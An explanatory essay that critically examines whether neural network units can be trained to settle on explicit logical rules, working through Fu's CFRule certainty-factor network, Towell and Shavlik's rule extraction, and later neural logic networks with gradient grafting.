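# Can the hidden units of a neural network be trained to settle on explicit rules?

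## What it means for a unit to settle on a rule

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of many small computing elements, called units or neurons, each of which turns several numbers into one. How a unit does this depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A trained network may predict very well, but a person who reads its weights usually learns little about why it answers as it does. Some researchers have therefore tried to build a different kind of unit, which training drives to an explicit rule, such as "x1 and not x2", that a person can write down and check without running the network. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what "drives to a rule" means. The usual word for it is convergence, which people use for at least three different outcomes.

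### Units, weights and gradient descent

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to another number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias. For the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Their activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit outputs 0.666.

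The simplest activation function for yes/no decisions is a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The bias is then a threshold with its sign reversed, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). If the bias is −1.5, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 1.5 for the unit to output 1.

Training starts from small random weights and a measure of error. Rumelhart and colleagues use half the squared difference between each output y and the desired output d, summed over all examples: E = ½ Σ (y − d)². Gradient descent then changes every weight by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and ε is a small step size. For a single unit with no activation function, this gives Δw = ε(d − y)x, where x is the input to that weight. If the desired output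 is 1, the actual output is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the weight on an input of 1 goes up by 0.04, and the weight on an input of 0 does not change. Hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, have no desired output of their own. Backpropagation, the method the 1986 paper describes, calculates their share of the error from the units they feed into.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* why this procedure does not work with a hard threshold. The threshold's slope is infinite at the jump and zero everywhere else, so the derivative does not show which way to adjust the weights. Trainable networks have traditionally used the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−total)), a smooth S-shaped curve that comes close to 0 or 1 only when the total is far from zero.

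E measures only the errors in the network's outputs, so two sets of hidden weights that give the same outputs have the same error, even if a person can read one set but not the other. Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although better sets exist. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely met bad local minima, and then only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. This is a slight problem for training units to settle on rules, because a network with exactly one hidden unit per rule has few connections to spare.

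### Rules as weights

Suppose every input is a yes/no fact, coded as 1 or 0. A literal is an input or its negation, such as "x1" or "not x2". An "and" rule holds when all of its literals hold. A rule set joins several "and" rules by "or", so it answers yes when any of them holds. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993) note in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that such a rule is an "and" when M = N and an "or" when M = 1.

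The form of the rules affects whether people can read them. One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems has the condition "exactly two of these six facts hold". Writing this as a rule set takes 15 rules with six literals each, while M-of-N conditions express it in one line as "at least two of the six, and not at least three".

A threshold unit can compute many such rules. Weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0.5 give "x1 and not x2". Weights of 1 on all N inputs with a threshold of M − ½ give an M-of-N rule. The table below shows "at least 2 of 3" computed with two different sets of weights.

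| x1 | x2 | x3 | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 (threshold 1.5) | Total with weights 1, 9, 9.5 (threshold 9.8) | Output of both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 19.5 | 1 |

Both units compute the same function. In the unit with weights 1, 9 and 9.5, x1 counts just as much as the other two inputs, though someone who looked only at the weights would probably say it hardly counts.

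If a sigmoid replaced the hard threshold, the second unit would also give rather indefinite outputs. The row 1, 1, 0 clears the threshold by 0.2, which gives an output of about 0.55, while the row 0, 0, 1 falls short by 0.3 and gives about 0.43. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 20 sharpens these outputs to about 0.98 and 0.002, but the weight on x1 still looks just as negligible relative to the other weights.

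### Two hidden units that share out a task

It is harder to say what it means for a unit to settle on a rule when several hidden units work together. In an example from the 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to tell whether a string of six binary inputs is symmetric about its middle. A person would write the condition as "x1 equals x6, x2 equals x5 and x3 equals x4". The network had solved the task after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible strings.

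One hidden unit ended up with the weights 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2 on the inputs x1 to x6. The other had nearly the same weights with the signs reversed. Divided by 3.6, the first unit's weights are roughly 4, −1, 2, −2, 1 and −4, so it comes on when 4x1 + 2x3 + x5 is greater than 4x6 + 2x4 + x2. This compares two binary numbers, one with the digits x1, x3, x5 and the other with the digits x6, x4, x2. The other hidden unit comes on when the inequality runs the opposite way. Either unit suppresses the output when it is on. If both are off, the two numbers are equal, which happens only for a symmetric string.

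Neither unit corresponds to "x1 equals x6" or to either of the other two conditions. Nor does either unit correspond to one of the six rules of asymmetry, such as "x1 and not x6" or "x5 and not x2". "x1 and not x6" is always enough to switch on the unit with the weight of 14.2 on x1, but "x5 and not x2" isn't, because that unit stays off if x6 is 1 and x1 is 0. Each hidden unit comes on for 28 of the 64 strings, a mixed set that makes sense only alongside the other unit's 28. The solution is elegant, as Rumelhart and colleagues say, but it isn't made of the task's rules.

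Ordinary training can still produce recognisable units. In the same paper, a network learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit came to separate the English people from the Italians, and another encoded a person's generation. The training procedure also shrank every weight slightly at each step, to make the weights easier to interpret. These features are meaningful but fall some way short of rules. Feucht and Bau mention less clear-cut units in language models, which respond to several different word sequences. This may reflect superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

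### Three outcomes that share a name

People say that a unit has converged to a rule in three senses, which we can call readability, fidelity and recovery. Readability means that the unit's weights have settled at values someone can read as a rule. Fidelity means that this rule gives the same answer as the unit on every input. Recovery means that the rule is a target rule, one that generated the labels in the data. A unit can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

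The earlier unit with weights 1, 9 and 9.5 shows how a rule can be readable without being faithful to the unit. A natural reading ignores the small weight and gives "x2 and x3", which is clear but wrong in two rows of the table. Towell and Shavlik trace most errors of this sort to the combined effect of light links that the rule leaves out. In one of their examples, their method sorts a unit's seven links into four with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1, drops the light ones and arrives at "2 of 3". With a threshold of, say, 11, this rule is exactly right, since one heavy link and all four light ones add up to only 10.5. If the threshold were 10, that total would be enough to activate the unit, and "2 of 3" would give the wrong answer on three of the 128 possible inputs.

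They use the term fidelity for how often the rules give the same answer as the network, and they measured it for whole networks rather than single units. On one DNA sequence classification task, the rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples. Agreement was 95% on the examples the network got right and 31% on those it got wrong. The low agreement on errors is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a network's mistakes by reading its rules.

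Fidelity without recovery is easiest to see in exclusive-or, a task where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its natural rule set is "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1". A network could have one hidden unit for each of these two rules and an output unit that computes "or". The 1985 report gives a smaller solution. A single hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it computes "x1 and x2" exactly. The output unit, with a threshold of 0.5, receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2. The network is right on all four inputs, and its hidden unit is fully readable, but "x1 and x2" is not in the natural rule set and describes a case where the answer is no.

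One might reply that this network cheats, by giving its hidden unit a negative weight. So suppose that every hidden unit must be an "and" rule and that the output unit may only join them by "or". Let the labels come from the rule set

- (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x3) or (x3 and not x1).

Now compare it with

- (x2 and not x1) or (x3 and not x2) or (x1 and not x3).

Both sets of rules amount to "the three inputs are not all equal", so they agree on all eight possible input combinations, but they have no rule in common. A network could settle on the second set with perfect fidelity and perfect predictions without containing a single target rule, and no amount of data could reveal this. Any proof of recovery therefore has to include conditions that exclude such cases.

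Incomplete data makes recovery even harder. If the target rule is "x1 and x2", and x3 equals x2 in every training example, then "x1 and x3" fits the sample just as well, though new data would at least expose this mistake.

### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

There are two broad ways to get rules out of a network. One is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) divides such methods into three kinds: decompositional methods derive rules from the network's parameters, pedagogical methods derive them from its behaviour, and eclectic methods do both.

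Towell and Shavlik's method is decompositional. It groups links of similar weight, sets every weight in a group to the group's average and deletes the groups that don't affect the unit's output. Then it retrains the biases to compensate for these changes and writes out what is left as rules, so the rules describe a modified copy of the network. The method also assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1. As the sigmoid example showed, whether this is true depends on the size of the weights.

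The cruder alternative is to search directly for sets of links whose weights together exceed the threshold. A unit with n links has 2^n possible sets, which is more than a million for n = 20. When Towell and Shavlik tried a capped version of this search on another DNA task, they got 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total, so many that the rules barely explain the network.

The other way is to choose the units and the training method so that a person can read the trained weights directly. This should make reading faster, because the person looks at each weight once instead of searching through combinations of weights. Fidelity is still a question, because the trained weights may not match their ideal values exactly and someone has to decide which of them count.

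Explicit rules are useful because a person can check a rule against what is already known about the subject and correct it by removing a condition. They can also help people trust a network, since Towell and Shavlik argue that it is hard to be confident in one whose decisions nobody understands.

The question took its present form in 2001, when Fu's *Multi-Channel Parallel Adaptation Theory for Rule Discovery* called for a network in which training takes each unit to a target rule. Fu objected that in ordinary networks the weights of a single unit do "not bear meaningful knowledge". That claim is a bit strong given the family-tree units, but it fits the symmetry network well enough.

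Fu also defines target rules more loosely than above, as rules "inferring (or explaining)" the class the network has to recognise. Both of the "not all equal" rule sets would qualify under this definition. Fu's claim about training is more ambitious, because it requires each unit to settle on a different one of the rules "embedded in the data". It doesn't matter which unit settles on which rule, so a network with three units has six equivalent arrangements. Fu built a system called CFRule to show that this could be done.

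## CFRule: a 2001 network built to converge to rules

CFRule has one layer of hidden units, which Fu calls channels, and a single output. The network learns one class at a time, such as "this patient has diabetes". Each channel should end up with one "and" rule for that class, and the output combines the channels with a soft version of "or". With the right weights, the whole network is a rule set. It differs from an ordinary network mainly in using another formula instead of the weighted sum.

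### How a channel computes "and"

Fu codes each input as 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. A channel has a weight between −1 and 1 for every input, plus a bias, and it multiplies inputs by weights in the usual way. It then sorts the products by sign and combines each group separately:

- The positive part is 1 − Π(1 − x), where x runs over the products that are zero or more.
- The negative part is −1 + Π(1 + y), where y runs over the negative products.

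Π stands for multiplying all the brackets together. The channel's activation is the sum of the two parts, and the bias counts as one more product. For example, positive products of 0.5 and 0.8 give a positive part of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The positive part never exceeds 1 and the negative part never falls below −1, however many products there are.

Fu builds a channel for the rule "x1 and not x2 and x7" by setting the bias to 1, the weights on x1 and x7 to 1, the weight on x2 to −1 and all other weights to 0. If x1 and x7 are true and x2 is false, all three products are 1. The positive part is then 1, the negative part is 0, and the activation is 1. If x2 is true instead, its product is −1. The negative part drops to −1 + (1 − 1) = −1, which cancels the positive part and leaves an activation of 0. Further failed literals change nothing, because the negative part is already at its minimum.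 The same construction works for any "and" rule (Fu's Theorem 3.1).

A channel that is still in training gives values in between. With a bias of 1 and weights of 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8, one failed literal gives an activation of 0.2 and two give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Gradient descent needs these gradual changes, which a hard threshold doesn't provide.

The network multiplies each channel's activation by an output weight between 0 and 1, then combines the results with the same formula to get its output. The output weight is also the rule's confidence, which Fu calls its certainty factor. Two active channels with output weights of 0.8 give an output of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the output is 0 if no channel is active. So k channels can encode any set of k rules (Theorem 3.2). Both theorems establish only that suitable weights exist. Threshold units can represent any rule set too, so the main advantage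 of Fu's design is that a channel can compute its rule exactly, which a sigmoid unit can't, and still be trained by gradient descent.

The formula comes from MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases by adding up evidence from experts' rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the program's history, explains why its developers changed the formula in about 1977. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the belief in a diagnosis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required. This is a defect in a program that weighs evidence, but an "and" rule needs this behaviour because one failed condition has to overrule all the others. Fu kept the old version. The revised one divides the total by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, so a channel with a bias of 1 and a failed literal of weight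 0.8 would have an activation of 0.2/0.2 = 1, as if nothing had failed.

### Training and the regression-based start

Fu trains the network by gradient descent on the same squared error that Rumelhart and colleagues used, here between the label T, which is 1 or 0, and the output M. The update for an input weight is Δw = η d (∂φ/∂w), where η is the step size and φ is the channel's activation. The factor d is the error T − M multiplied by the rate at which M changes with φ. The slope ∂φ/∂w depends on the sign of the input's product with its weight:

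- If the product is zero or more, the slope is the input times Π(1 − x) over the other products that are zero or more.
- If the product is negative, the slope is the input times Π(1 + y) over the other negative products.

When the bias is 1, the slope of every weight whose product is zero or more contains a factor of 1 − 1 = 0, so only the input weights that disagree with the current input can change.

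Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so Fu also uses a linear regression to help set the starting weights. The regression predicts the label as a weighted sum of the inputs, which gives a coefficient for each input. The starting weights are random, except that for each input, the products of each channel's output weight and its weight on that input must add up to the input's coefficient. If the coefficient for x1 is 0.3 and three channels each have an output weight of 0.5, their weights on x1 could be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

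Fu justifies the regression as a starting point by noting that the combining function is almost linear when its arguments are small, with an error of around 10% if each is below 0.1. That is true for a few inputs but not for many. Ten products of 0.1 add up to 1, while the combining function gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The regression also provides no guidance for some rule sets. In exclusive-or, each input counts towards "yes" in one rule and against it in the other, so its coefficient is zero on balanced data. The starting point could still be useful without being accurate, and Fu tested whether it helped.

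### The simulation

The test used 20 inputs and three planted rules:

- x1 and not x2 and x7
- x1 and not x4 and x5
- x6 and x11

Fu generated 100 random training instances and another 100 for testing, and labelled an instance positive if any of the rules held. Fu then trained a three-channel network 25 times from the regression-based start and 25 times from random weights, with the same step size and stopping condition. The mean test error was 1.2% with the regression-based start and 3.3% with random weights. The mean training errors were 1.0% and 2.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

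For one training run, Fu also shows how the weights developed. An epoch is one pass through the training instances.

| Epoch | Channel 1: x1, x2, x7 | Channel 2: x1, x4, x5 | Channel 3: x6, x11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016, −0.073, 0.005 | 0.144, −0.166, 0.087 | 0.387, 0.479 |
| 5 | 0.202, −0.249, 0.133 | 0.506, −0.348, 0.385 | 1, 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.313, −0.420, 0.256 | 0.868, −0.719, 0.725 | 1, 1 |
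| 20 | 0.851, −0.802, 0.789 | 1, −0.983, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 30 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1 |

All eight weights have the right sign and reach full strength, and two channels share x1 without interfering with each other. Fu leaves out the biases and the other 52 input weights, which ended up at "about zero". If those weights were negligible, this run recovered all three target rules.

The order in which the channels finished probably reflects how many training instances matched each rule alone. If each input is true half the time, the two-literal rule holds in a quarter of all instances and each three-literal rule in an eighth. About 20 of the 100 training instances would match only the third rule, compared with about seven for each of the others, so channel 3 had the most such instances.

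The paper doesn't report how many runs ended with all the channels matching the rules. Fu reasons correctly that a network that has converged to the target rules should have errors close to zero, but low error doesn't establish that the network has converged to them. A network that misses the first rule completely and has the other two exactly right would be wrong on only about 7% of instances. If four of the 25 runs with the regression-based start failed in this way and the other 21 were perfect, the mean error would be 1.1%, very close to the reported figure. It would be almost the same if all 25 runs had found the three rules and each had misclassified one test instance. The recovery rate could therefore be anything from modest to perfect.

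The simulation was also easy in that it had as many channels as rules. Fu acknowledges that nobody knows the right number of channels for real data and recommends the smallest number that fits the training instances. The paper doesn't test how the network behaves with two or four channels for three rules.

### The stability theorem

The channels in the table finish at different times. Fu worries that a channel that has found its rule could drift away from it, because it keeps receiving updates while the others are still making mistakes. Fu intends Theorem 4.1 to rule this out. According to the theorem, if a channel's bias is exactly 1 and all its input weights are exactly 1, −1 or 0, a training step on any instance leaves the input weights unchanged unless exactly one literal of the channel's rule fails on that instance. Fu calls such an instance a near miss.

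The proof follows from the slopes. If no literal fails, every product is zero or more, and the bias makes every slope 0. If two or more literals fail, each of their slopes contains a factor of 1 + (−1) = 0 from another failed literal, and the bias still makes the remaining slopes 0. If exactly one literal fails, no other negative product makes its slope 0, so the error can change its weight.

The proof doesn't require the channel to have found a target rule. The calculations in the rest of this discussion of the theorem are not Fu's, but they use only the published formulas. Suppose the target rule is "x1 and x2", and a network with a single channel has settled on the broader rule "x1". Its bias, its weight on x1 and its output weight are all 1, and its other weights are 0. When x1 is true and x2 is false, the label is 0 and the output is 1, so the error is as large as it can be. Because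 x1 agrees with its weight and the weight on x2 is 0, every input weight still has a slope of zero, and the channel stays at "x1".

This instance does lower the output weight, from 1 to 0.8 with a step size of 0.2. If x2 is true in half of the cases in which x1 is true, the output weight ends up fluctuating around 0.5, so the wrong rule gets a confidence of about one half. Fu's procedure for reading off rules deletes those with low certainty factors and might delete this one, but the rule set would then contain no rule where it should have "x1 and x2".

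Training works better on rules that are too narrow. If the channel holds "x1 and x2 and x3", a positive instance in which only x3 is false is a near miss. The error is 1, the slope is −1, and the weight on x3 drops from 1 to 0.8, as it should. An exact pattern can only become more general, though Fu writes that near misses make a pattern "a little more general or specific". The weights in the rule are already at their limit of 1 or −1, and those at 0 can't move as long as the bias is 1.

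This is less serious for CFRule than it looks, because it depends on the weight being exactly 0. Take the channel that had settled on "x1" again, with the same negative instance and the same step size, but give x2 a tiny weight:

| Weight on x2 before the step | Activation | Error T − M | Slope for this weight | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1 | 0.208 |
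| −0.01 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.01 |

The activation is flat on one side of a weight of 0 and changes as fast as the weight on the other. With a weight of 0.01, x2 disagrees with its weight, nothing blocks the update, and a single step moves the weight a fifth of the way to the missing literal. With a weight of −0.01, the channel is still stuck on this instance, but a positive instance can free it once the output weight has fallen. At an output weight of 0.5, an instance in which x1 and x2 are both true moves the weight from −0.01 to about 0.04, and negative instances can then raise it further.

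Trained weights are rarely exactly 0, so a network would often move away from a wrong rule of this kind, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to correct rules either. If a channel holds "x1 and x2" with a stray weight of 0.01 on x3, a positive instance in which x3 is false causes an error of 0.01 and reduces the stray weight to 0.008. The channel stays close to the right rule because it makes hardly any mistakes, which is also why a good solution is stable in any network trained by gradient descent.

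The exception for near misses also covers many instances. Half of all random instances are near misses for a rule with two literals, and three in eight are for a rule with three. Some of these instances are positive because of another rule that the network hasn't learned yet, and they pull a correct weight away from 1. In Fu's table, channel 3 was at full strength by epoch 10, when no weight in channel 1 exceeded 0.42 in magnitude. Channel 3 was still at full strength at every later epoch shown, but the theorem covers only about half of the instances it was trained on between those epochs.

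Fu presents the essence of the paper as a proof that the network "will gradually converge to the correct rules". The paper proves only that suitable weights exist and that an exact pattern mostly stays where it is, so training could still end somewhere else. Fu is more careful in the conclusion, claiming only that these conditions "encourage" the network to move toward the target rules. Fu also admits to having "not been able to prove or demonstrate" this kind of convergence in any other type of network, which leaves open whether other networks lack it. The paper doesn't train any other network on the three planted rules, so it can't show that the certainty-factor formula was responsible for the success.

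### Reading off the rules

After training, Fu uses a threshold to turn each channel into a rule. Fu first scales the channel's input weights so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. Inputs with weights at or above the threshold go into the rule as they are, those with weights at or below minus the threshold go in with a "not", and the rest are left out. The output weight becomes the rule's certainty factor. Finally, Fu removes rules with low certainty factors and rules that another rule already covers.

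The default threshold is 0.5, and the only alternatives Fu considers are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.8. A higher threshold gives shorter and more general rules, so Fu recommends the highest one that keeps the training error acceptable. The computation grows only linearly with the number of weights.

Because of the scaling, every channel produces a rule with at least one literal, even if training has barely begun, so a readable rule is no evidence that the channel has converged. The rule may also differ from the channel because small weights add up, as Towell and Shavlik found in ordinary networks. Suppose a channel has a bias of 1, a weight of 1 on x1 and weights of 0.4 on x2, x3 and x4. At a threshold of 0.5 its rule is "x1", but if x1 is true and the other three are false, its activation is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Fu claims that the threshold is enough "in whatever circumstances", but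 the paper does not report how often the rules agree with the network they came from.

### DNA and hepatitis

Fu tried CFRule on two real problems and compared it with C4.5, a widely used program that derives rules from decision trees. The first problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where a gene begins. The data consist of 106 strings of 57 bases each, and half the strings contain a promoter. The network had four yes/no inputs per position, or 228 in total, which is more than twice the number of strings. Fu needed at least three channels to bring the training error below 2%.

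Fu split the strings into two halves, learned rules on each half and tested them on the other. CFRule's rules were wrong on 12.8% of the strings (about 14), averaged over five runs with different starting weights, and C4.5's rules were wrong on 23.9% (about 25). Both error rates come from applying the extracted rules literally, so they measure something a person could use. The five runs shared a single random split, though, and with so few strings another split might give a noticeably different gap.

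From all 106 strings, CFRule learned these three rules, in which the numbers are positions relative to the start of the gene:

- G at −34, and not G at −33, and not G at −12
- T at −36, and T at −35, and not C at −31, and not G at −12
- A at −45, and T at −36, and T at −35

Biologists already knew the typical promoter sequences, TTGACA at positions −36 to −31 and TATAAT at −13 to −8. Nine of the ten literals agree with them. This is encouraging, but four of the nine have the form "not G" or "not C", which any of the other three bases would satisfy. The tenth literal, A at −45, lies outside both regions, and Fu connects it with another theory of how promoters work.

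The target rules here are probably not three "and" rules. Mahoney and Mooney (1993), in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases*, point out that promoters are thought to follow M-of-N rules, because a protein can bind to the DNA at several sites and only needs enough of them. If the true condition were, for example, that at least nine of the twelve typical bases are present, expressing it would take 220 "and" rules. Three channels could only approximate this condition, however well each converged.

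The second problem was to predict which hepatitis patients would do badly, from 155 cases with 19 attributes and many missing values. Fu again split the cases into two halves and found error rates of 5.3% for CFRule and 7.1% for C4.5, a difference of about three patients. Trained on all the cases, both programs produced the same single rule, which predicts a bad outcome for male patients who take no steroids and have an albumin level below 3.7. Fu takes the agreement as a sign that the rule is "true in a global sense". The agreement does suggest that the data strongly favour this rule, but both programs were trained on the same 155 patients and could have fitted the same chance pattern. It also means that CFRule wasn't needed to find the rule. The network had two channels for this problem and yielded one rule, so at least one channel did not contribute a separate rule. Fu used an old version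 of the data set, which makes it hard to compare the error rates with those of other studies.

### Earlier papers and outside tests

CFRule was the latest in a series of networks that Fu had built on certainty factors. In *Learning in certainty-factor-based multilayer neural networks for classification*, Fu (1998) argued that such networks need relatively few examples to generalise correctly. Later works that cite this paper include one on a convolutional network for detecting rumours on social media, which is meant to classify events early rather than recover rules. In *A neural-network model for learning domain rules*, Fu (1998) analysed how the activation function makes rules easier to learn from a limited number of instances. Fu (2000) extended the approach to inputs that aren't yes/no facts in *The certainty factor-based neural network in continuous classification domains*.

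The closest precursor is DOMRUL. Fu and Shortliffe (2000), in *The application of certainty factors to neural computing for rule discovery*, tested it in a made-up domain, where it found complex rules considerably more accurately than C4.5, both with and without noise in the data. They also proved that these networks are quantizable, which roughly means that a few discrete levels can replace the continuous weights. Fu relies on this result to limit CFRule to four possible thresholds. Shortliffe had developed certainty factors for MYCIN, but he and Heckerman set out the method's theoretical and practical limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended belief networks, which rest on probability theory, as a promising alternative. This criticism affects the confidence that CFRule attaches to a rule more than the rule itself, since a channel can compute "and" whatever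 its numbers mean as probabilities.

All of this support comes from Fu and a co-author. No one else seems to have repeated the CFRule simulation, though doing so would be easy because it has only 20 inputs and three channels.

The nearest thing to an outside test predates CFRule. Mahoney and Mooney had built RAPTURE, a network that starts from an expert's rules and uses backpropagation to adjust their certainty factors. If the network still misclassifies training examples, a separate procedure adds new rules one at a time. In *Comparing Methods for Refining Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases*, Mahoney and Mooney (1994) asked whether gradient descent could also add the new rules. They connected every unit to every unit in the layer below, gave the new links a weight of 0.1 and let training determine which ones mattered.

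On the promoter data, the fully connected network took nearly five minutes to train on 90 examples, compared with 20 seconds for RAPTURE, and produced far more complex rules with slightly lower accuracy. Shrinking all the weights a little at each step helped, but the rules were still too complex. They were also too complex on a set of 115 infectious-disease cases, where shrinking the weights made only a marginal difference.

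This counts somewhat against the idea that certainty-factor units settle on clean rules on their own. However, RAPTURE's units differ from Fu's channels in that they mostly add up evidence, and they form an "and" by taking the minimum of the inputs. Mahoney and Mooney also kept every link with a weight of at least 0.01, while Fu would have ignored any weight below half of a channel's largest. Some of the clutter may have come from how they read the network rather than how it had learned.

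## Training methods that push weights towards readable values

Several later networks share CFRule's basic plan of "and" units feeding an "or", but their designers put more work into training. A unit needs a strong enough learning signal to find a rule, and its weights must settle at values that can be rounded to whole numbers without changing what the network does. Any change from rounding is the rounding loss, which is called the discretisation gap in many papers.

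### Weights as probabilities

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, treat each weight of an "and" unit as a probability. A weight of 0.8 on x1 stands for an 80% probability that the rule requires x1, and a weight of −0.8 stands for the same probability that it requires "not x1". With inputs c of 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit outputs a × Πf, where a is a bias between 0 and 1 and every input contributes one factor f:

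- f = 1 − w(1 − c) if its weight w is positive
- f = 1 − |w|c if its weight w is negative

An "or" unit has weights between 0 and 1 and a bias o, and it outputs 1 − (1 − o)Π(1 − wc).

The biases account for missing information. If the data record whether an object is a ball but not its colour, the bias a in a unit for "green ball" can store the proportion of balls that are green. Similarly, the bias o is the probability that the answer is yes even when none of the rules holds. Training starts with a = 1 and o = 0, so the biases have no effect at first.

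One of the paper's examples is a unit with weights of 0.80 on "ball", −0.65 on "green" and 0.15 on "heavy". Rounding gives 1, −1 and 0, or "ball and not green". With a = 1, the two versions compare as follows:

| Object | Output with trained weights | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball, not green | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Light ball, not green | 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 | 1 |
| Heavy green ball | 1 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 0 |
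| Light green ball | 1 × 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30 | 0 |

With the trained weights, the output never exceeds 0.2 for objects that aren't balls. If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, rounding the weights doesn't change any answers.

Small weights can still add up if a unit has many inputs, as they could in CFRule. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on x1 and weights of 0.01 on 200 irrelevant inputs. If x1 is true and half of the others are false, the output is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which counts as a no. Rounding the small weights to 0 raises the output to 1, which changes the answer to yes.

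On yes/no inputs, this "and" unit computes the same value as one of Fu's channels with a bias of 1. In both, a true literal contributes a factor of 1 and a false literal contributes 1 − |w|. The "or" formula with o = 0 also matches Fu's. Perreault and colleagues trace their units to early-1990s work on fuzzy logic rather than to CFRule, so two lines of research seem to have reached the same formula independently.

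### Why long products stop learning

The formula can make training very slow, because the slopes become tiny when a unit has many inputs. In an "and" unit with 20 inputs and 20 weights, all at 0.5, every factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the output is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003. The slope for any one weight is −0.5 times the product of the other 19 factors, or about −0.002. With a step size of 0.1, even an error of 1 would move the weight by only 0.0002. Definite inputs don't help much, since ten failed literals with weights of 0.5 give an output of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

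This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it is closely related to Fu's stability theorem. Two failed literals at full weight stop a finished channel from changing, which is what Fu wanted at the end of training. Early in training, however, many failed literals at partial weight hinder learning because they nearly stop a unit from changing before it has learned anything.

Small starting weights keep the factors close to 1 for a while. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, consider this insufficient for hundreds of inputs. Even with weights of 0.05, 200 failed literals bring the output down to about 0.00004. Their method instead passes the product v through the function 1/(1 − ln v), where ln is the natural logarithm. This function is 1 when v is 1 and approaches 0 much more slowly than v does. The table shows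 its effect when all inputs and weights are 0.5.

| Number of inputs | Output, plain product | Size of slope, plain product | Output, new function | Size of slope, new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.26 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

A unit with 100 inputs learns slowly with this change and not at all without it, but it no longer computes "and" exactly. To keep the logarithm finite, Wang and colleagues add a tiny constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to every factor, so a unit with perfect weights and one failed literal outputs about 0.04 instead of 0. The larger learning signal also doesn't move the weights towards whole numbers.

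### Gradient grafting

Wang and colleagues train their network, the Rule-based Representation Learner, with a method called gradient grafting. Every logical layer has one version with continuous weights between 0 and 1 and another with the same weights rounded to 0 or 1. Each training step computes the error from the rounded network's output, copies the gradient at that output onto the output of the continuous network, and backpropagates from there to the weights.

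The slopes have to come from the continuous version because the rounded one often has none, for the same reason as Fu's finished channels.

For example, suppose grafting uses the plain product formula and a step size of 0.2 to train a unit whose target rule is "x1". The unit has weights of 0.9 on x1 and 0.6 on x2, which round to "x1 and x2". When x1 is true and x2 is false, the rounded unit outputs 0 although the label is 1. The error is 1 and the slope for the weight on x2 is −1, so that weight falls to 0.4. The unit now rounds to "x1" and makes no more mistakes, so the weight stops changing. Ordinary training would keep lowering it, because the continuous output is still only 0.6. Grafting doesn't need the weights to reach whole numbers, since only the rounded network makes predictions after training.

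These units can also escape the kind of wrong rule that CFRule could get stuck on. If the target is "x1 and x2" and the unit has settled on "x1" with a weight of exactly 0 on x2, the slope for x2 is still −1 when x1 is true and x2 is false. Training on three such examples raises the weight to 0.6, which rounds to 1 and completes the rule. This works because the weights never go below 0, so the slope isn't cut off there as it is in CFRule. But "not x2" needs its own input and weight, which doubles the number of weights.

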